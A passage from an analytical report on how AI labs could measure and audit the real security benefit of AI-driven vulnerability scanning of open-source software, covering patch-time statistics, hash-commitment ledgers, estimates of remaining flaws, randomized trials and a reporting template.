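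Time logs will probably understate the burden, since overwhelmed volunteers are the least likely to fill them in. A lab could also reduce the hours per report by splitting one long report into ten short ones, so it should publish the hours per serious flaw fixed too. Telling its model to discard doubtful reports could reduce the hours as well, but correct reports could be lost. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, models rejected 1,232 of their own reports, and reviewers later judged 680 of those correct, although many described flaws that the model had also reported elsewhere.

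The total should also include the hours maintainers spend, before the first report, preparing a list of the attacks their project tries to prevent. The Apache Software Foundation found that scans cost about a fifth less when a project had first reviewed such a list. Maintainers also didn't have to read findings outside the list's scope.

Averaging only the fixed flaws makes patching look faster than it is. Suppose maintainers fix three of seven reported flaws, after 10, 14 and 18 days, and leave the other four open for more than 100 days. The average for the fixed flaws is 14 days, but the median time to fix all seven is over 100 days. Anthropic's two-week average for serious flaws had this problem. Most of the flaws it had reported by May were still open in November, so the median time to fix them is almost certainly longer than five months.

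A lab can also make the wait look shorter by measuring it from the day it reports a flaw rather than the day it finds it. If it finds a flaw in March and reports it in September, users have already been exposed for six months. The lab should measure from discovery and give the report date separately, so that nobody blames maintainers for the lab's delay.

The share of users updated is the hardest of the five to measure for shared software. Google can see which version of Chrome people are running, but the distributor of a library can only count downloads. One company's automatic systems may download the same version a thousand times, while a scan viewer with its own copy of the library may never download it. Averaging only the products with good data would leave out many of the users who are slowest to update. A lab should give a separate figure for each product and write "unknown" where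 it has none.

To measure exploitation, a lab should count every exploited flaw in the software it searched, no matter who found it. If it counted only its own findings, a lab that found 500 harmless flaws and missed the one attackers used would report an exploitation rate of zero. The lab should also report whether and when it found each exploited flaw before the attack. If it missed the flaw, a better search might have helped. If it reported the flaw six months before the attack, the money would have done more good at a later step, such as patching. The count will still omit secret attacks, and a lab could keep its rate low by searching software that nobody attacks.

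### What a hash commitment proves

Anthropic publishes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each finding before it publishes the details, so it can later show that it hasn't rewritten the finding.

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work out an unknown report from its hash, or to write a second document with the same hash. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, a standard hash function.

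Anthropic (2026) explains the procedure in the notes to its dashboard. Suppose it had found the flaw in the image library. It would write a document containing the project's name, the flaw's type, location and description, steps to reproduce it, and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm. At first it would publish only the document's hash. After reporting the flaw, it would add the severity ratings and the discovery date to its ledger. When the disclosure window closed, it would normally publish the document, and anyone could check that its hash matched the one in the ledger.

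If the two hashes match, Anthropic has not altered the document since it made the commitment. It can't secretly raise the original severity rating after an attack, or rewrite a vague report to describe a flaw that somebody else has since published.

A match does not prove when Anthropic wrote the document. The ledger's "date committed" comes from the company's own records, and Anthropic says this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders can solve this by saving copies. In May, Coopersmith posted the dashboard's totals to a public mailing list, where anyone can still look them up. If someone saved the full list of hashes every day, they could catch any new entry that Anthropic backdated.

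Saved copies also let readers see changes that hashes do not cover. Three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reports were duplicates. Anthropic explained the change, but readers could not have detected it from the hashes alone. Readers also need to know when labels change. The published findings used to give the date Anthropic "reported to tracker" a flaw and now give the date it "discovered or logged" the flaw, which can be earlier. Anyone who measures the time to a patch from that date could get a longer time even if nobody had patched more slowly.

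The ledger doesn't prove the record is complete. In November it had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates. A dishonest lab could also publish hashes of 1,000 guesses and reveal only the 50 that turned out to be right. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a hash and by marking the findings it withdraws. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only a hash and a date. By VulnCheck's count, more than a quarter of the entries were duplicates or withdrawn.

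A hash commitment also doesn't show that a flaw matters, because a spelling mistake can be hashed just as well as a flaw that lets an attacker take over a hospital's computers. Even a perfect ledger doesn't show whether the hospital installed the patch.

### How many flaws are left?

A lab that removes 320 flaws slows attackers much more if 680 remain than if 9,700 do. Comparing two independent searches of the same code can give a rough estimate of how many flaws it originally had. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed using it to find out whether software flaws are rare enough for fixing one to make a difference.

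Suppose the first search finds 200 flaws and the second finds 150, of which 30 were also in the first. The second search has found 30 of the 200 known flaws, or 15%. If it is equally good at finding the unknown ones, its 150 flaws are 15% of the total, so the total is 1,000:

total = first search × second search ÷ flaws found by both = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

Together the searches have found 320 different flaws, so about 680 remain. If only three flaws had turned up in both searches, the estimated total would be 200 × 150 ÷ 3 = 10,000, with more than 9,600 remaining.

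The second estimate is much less certain, because one more shared flaw would reduce it from 10,000 to 7,500. The 95% range is roughly 750 to 1,400 with 30 shared flaws, and roughly 3,500 to 48,000 with three. Geer recommends a correction for small samples that gives estimates of about 980 and 7,600, but Webster and Kemp showed that this correction often underestimates the total. A lab should publish the range as well as the estimate.

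The method also assumes that the code stays the same between searches and that the flaws are about equally easy to find. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* therefore recommends counting one kind of bug at a time, and notes that nobody can estimate bugs of a kind not yet discovered. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) warns that the estimate may have little value if programmers are adding new flaws quickly.

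The most serious problem for AI labs is that the two searches must be independent, but similar models tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In the extreme case, if a lab runs a search twice and finds the same 200 flaws both times, the formula gives 200 × 200 ÷ 200 = 200, however many flaws remain undiscovered.

A recent test shows how large this error can be. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to review 265 code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a known flaw. Because the number of target flaws is known, we can apply the formula to pairs of searches and compare its estimates with the true number.

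| Two searches | Found by each | Found by both | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | 148 and 202 | 144 | 208 | 265 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without and with OpenAI's security tool | 148 and 126 | 117 | 159 | 265 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without and with Anthropic's security tool | 192 and 212 | 181 | 225 | 260 |

The two OpenAI models found 206 different flaws between them. A lab that relied on the formula would conclude that only about two remained, when 59 did. All eight models together still missed 23, while independent searches with the same success rates would have missed fewer than one. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether this was because those flaws were harder to find, because the models had learned from the same data, or because the scoring was too strict.

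The same thing happens when models search a larger body of code. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, the best combination used GLM-5.3, which found an average of 121 vulnerabilities per run and 160 different ones over two runs. The runs therefore had 82 in common, and the formula gives at most 179. All the models together found 265, coincidentally the same number as in the other test.

Estimating easy and hard flaws separately can reduce the error, as Geer suggests. Suppose that software has 200 easy flaws, of which each of two searches finds 60%, and 800 hard ones, of which each finds 5%. Each search finds about 160 flaws, with about 74 in common, so the formula gives 346 flaws instead of the actual 1,000. Applying the formula to each group separately gives 200 easy flaws and 800 hard ones. But the searches would share only about two hard flaws, so the estimate for hard flaws would be very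 uncertain. Nobody knows in advance which flaws are hard, either.

The two searches work better when their methods differ as much as possible, such as one by an AI model and one by human experts. But if one team examines the code for reading files and the other the code for network connections, they will find almost none of the same flaws, and the estimate will be far too high. It will also be too high if nobody notices that two differently worded reports describe the same flaw. Both teams should therefore search the same code, and a third party should match their findings. If the two searches use similar models, the lab should treat the result as a minimum.

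A lab can also test its search on flaws it has planted in a private copy of the code. If the lab finds 40 of 100 planted flaws and 80 real ones, the software probably has about 200 real flaws, assuming the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones.

Repeating a search after fixing everything it found gives another estimate of the total number of flaws, if the second search is just as thorough. Aggarwal and Singh, in *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, written for HackerOne, imagine an AI search that finds 800 flaws the first time and 720 the second. The estimate is the first number squared, divided by the difference between the two, or 640,000 ÷ 80 = 8,000. But chance alone could easily make the difference 10 or 150 instead of 80, which would change the estimate to 64,000 or about 4,300. Aggarwal and Singh conclude that flaws were always plentiful. That may be true, but their numbers are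 invented and so aren't evidence for it.

### A fair test

Testing whether a program prevents harm requires comparing the projects that received it with similar projects that did not. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would be misleading, because well-run projects are more likely to volunteer. The projects in Anthropic's OSS Scanner, for example, would probably have had fewer problems than others even without it.

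A lab could avoid this by enrolling eligible projects in random order. Suppose 600 projects apply. An outside statistician groups them by size, programming language and number of past flaws, then randomly picks half of each group to be scanned now and the other half a year later. Nobody scans the waiting projects and hides the results. Their maintainers can still use every other service, and anyone who comes across a serious flaw in a waiting project reports it immediately.

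Anthropic says it doesn't have enough people to check its findings, so some projects have to wait for help anyway, and drawing lots changes only which ones. If the lab could help them all at once, making some wait would be hard to justify.

The lab must publish the outcomes, the severity rules and the method of analysis before it randomly assigns projects to groups. Otherwise it could look at ten outcomes and report only the best one. It should also count projects in their original groups even if they drop out. If it excludes projects whose maintainers dropped out because the reports were too much work, the program will look better than it was.

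The main outcomes are the number of serious flaws that outsiders later find and the number that attackers exploit. Both should include only flaws that were already in the code when projects were randomly assigned, because a scan can't remove a flaw that programmers add later. Outsiders may search one group harder, perhaps because patches have drawn attention to it, which would skew the comparison. To correct for this, the lab can pay an independent team to search every project for the same number of hours at the end of the year, without telling the team which projects were scanned.

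Other AI companies will search some of the waiting projects in the meantime. This makes the difference between the groups smaller, but the test is still valid, because the lab's program added little if another company would have found the same flaws that year.

### Why counting attacks takes so many projects

Exploitation is the outcome that matters most, but it is rare. Atefi and colleagues found about one exploited flaw for every 700 Chromium reports. If its flaws were as attractive to attackers as Chromium's, a project with seven reported flaws a year would have about a 1% chance that one of them is exploited.

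Suppose the program halves that chance to 0.5%. With 500 projects in each group, the expected number of exploited projects is five without the program and 2.5 with it. Even if the program had no effect, its group would have at least three fewer exploited projects than the waiting group about one time in five, by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving at the usual 5% significance level, the test would need about 9,400 projects in total, split evenly between the groups. Anthropic had reported flaws to only 680 projects by November. Most projects are also less attractive targets than Chromium. If the chance of exploitation without the program is 0.1% instead of 1%, the test would need about 94,000 projects in total.

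Serious flaws found by outsiders are much more common than attacks, so a study can count them instead. Suppose the independent team finds an average of two serious flaws per project in the waiting group and 1.5 in the scanned group. If flaws turned up independently, about 110 projects in each group would be enough to detect this difference. But flaws cluster, with dozens in some projects and none in many others. Allowing for three times as much variation raises the number to about 330 in each group, or 660 in total, which a large lab could manage.

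This proxy can mislead because attackers may use different flaws from the ones outsiders find, as the browser data from Atefi and colleagues suggest. A program could remove a quarter of the flaws outsiders find without stopping a single attack. The proxy is least reliable if the independent team uses the same AI model as the lab, because the test would then mostly show that the lab had removed the flaws its own model can find. The team should use other methods and report internet-reachable flaws separately.

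Investigators can also work backward from known attacks. For each newly exploited flaw in software that a lab had searched, the lab could say whether it had found the flaw first and, if so, open the hash commitment to prove it. This would show where the program failed without requiring thousands of projects, but it would not show how many attacks the program prevented.

### Who could check the numbers?

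No single organization has all the data. The lab knows what it spent and what it found. Maintainers know how long the reports took them to handle, software companies know which versions their customers run, and government agencies and security companies know about attacks. A shared body would have to combine these records, perhaps as part of the shared evaluation infrastructure that the National Academies call for.

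The six security firms that check Anthropic's findings work for Anthropic, so someone independent should audit the results. Labs could pay into a common fund and let a public agency such as NIST choose the auditor. The auditor could draw 100 ledger entries at random and read the full documents confidentially. If all 100 are accurate, the auditor can be 95% sure that no more than about 3% of the ledger is wrong. To check for omissions, the auditor would also have to sample the raw candidates, including those the lab never put in the ledger.

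The technical details of unpatched flaws must stay secret, and so must the names of small projects that have them, because even a name helps attackers decide where to look. Companies will also want to hide which of their systems were vulnerable, and maintainers may not want their working hours published. A lab can still publish totals for large groups of projects, and it can name each project once that project has released a fix.

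Existing rules cover only part of this. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. This should improve the data on exploitation, but the notices go to the authorities rather than the public, and the law doesn't require an AI lab to report how many of its findings in other people's software led to fixes. In the United States, CISA's patching deadlines apply to federal agencies. Telang and Hydari's proposed disclosure rules would not measure maintainers' time or the harm averted.

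The foundations that accept money from AI labs could make a yearly report a condition of taking part, without waiting for a law.

### A one-page reporting template

| Item | What the lab reports | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Period and definitions | Start and end dates; what counts as a flaw, a report and a fix; any changes since the last report | Auditor |
| Spending | Cash, staff, outside checking and computing; credits used, at cost and at list price | Auditor, from the accounts |
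| Search | Projects searched; candidates found; number checked and how the lab chose them | Auditor, from the raw records |
| Reports | Number sent, with and without a human check; duplicates, withdrawals and rejections | Maintainers |
| Severity | Ratings by the model, the outside checker and the maintainer, side by side | Maintainers |
| Maintainers' time | Hours per report and per serious flaw fixed; share of sampled maintainers who answered | Foundation that pays for the time logs |
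| Fixes | Cost per accepted fix; share fixed after 30, 90 and 180 days; median days from discovery, including open reports; faulty or reversed fixes | Anyone, from public code; auditor for the rest |
| Installation | Share of users updated after 7, 30 and 90 days for each product, or "unknown" | Software companies and distributors |
| Remaining flaws | Two-search estimate with its 95% range; which models and methods each search used | Independent search team |
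| Exploitation | Every known exploited flaw in the searched software; whether and when the lab had found it | CISA, VulnCheck and incident investigators |
| Comparison group | The same outcomes for projects still waiting to enroll | Outside statistician |
| Audit | Who chose and paid the auditor; sample size; errors found; where to find saved copies of the ledger | Public |
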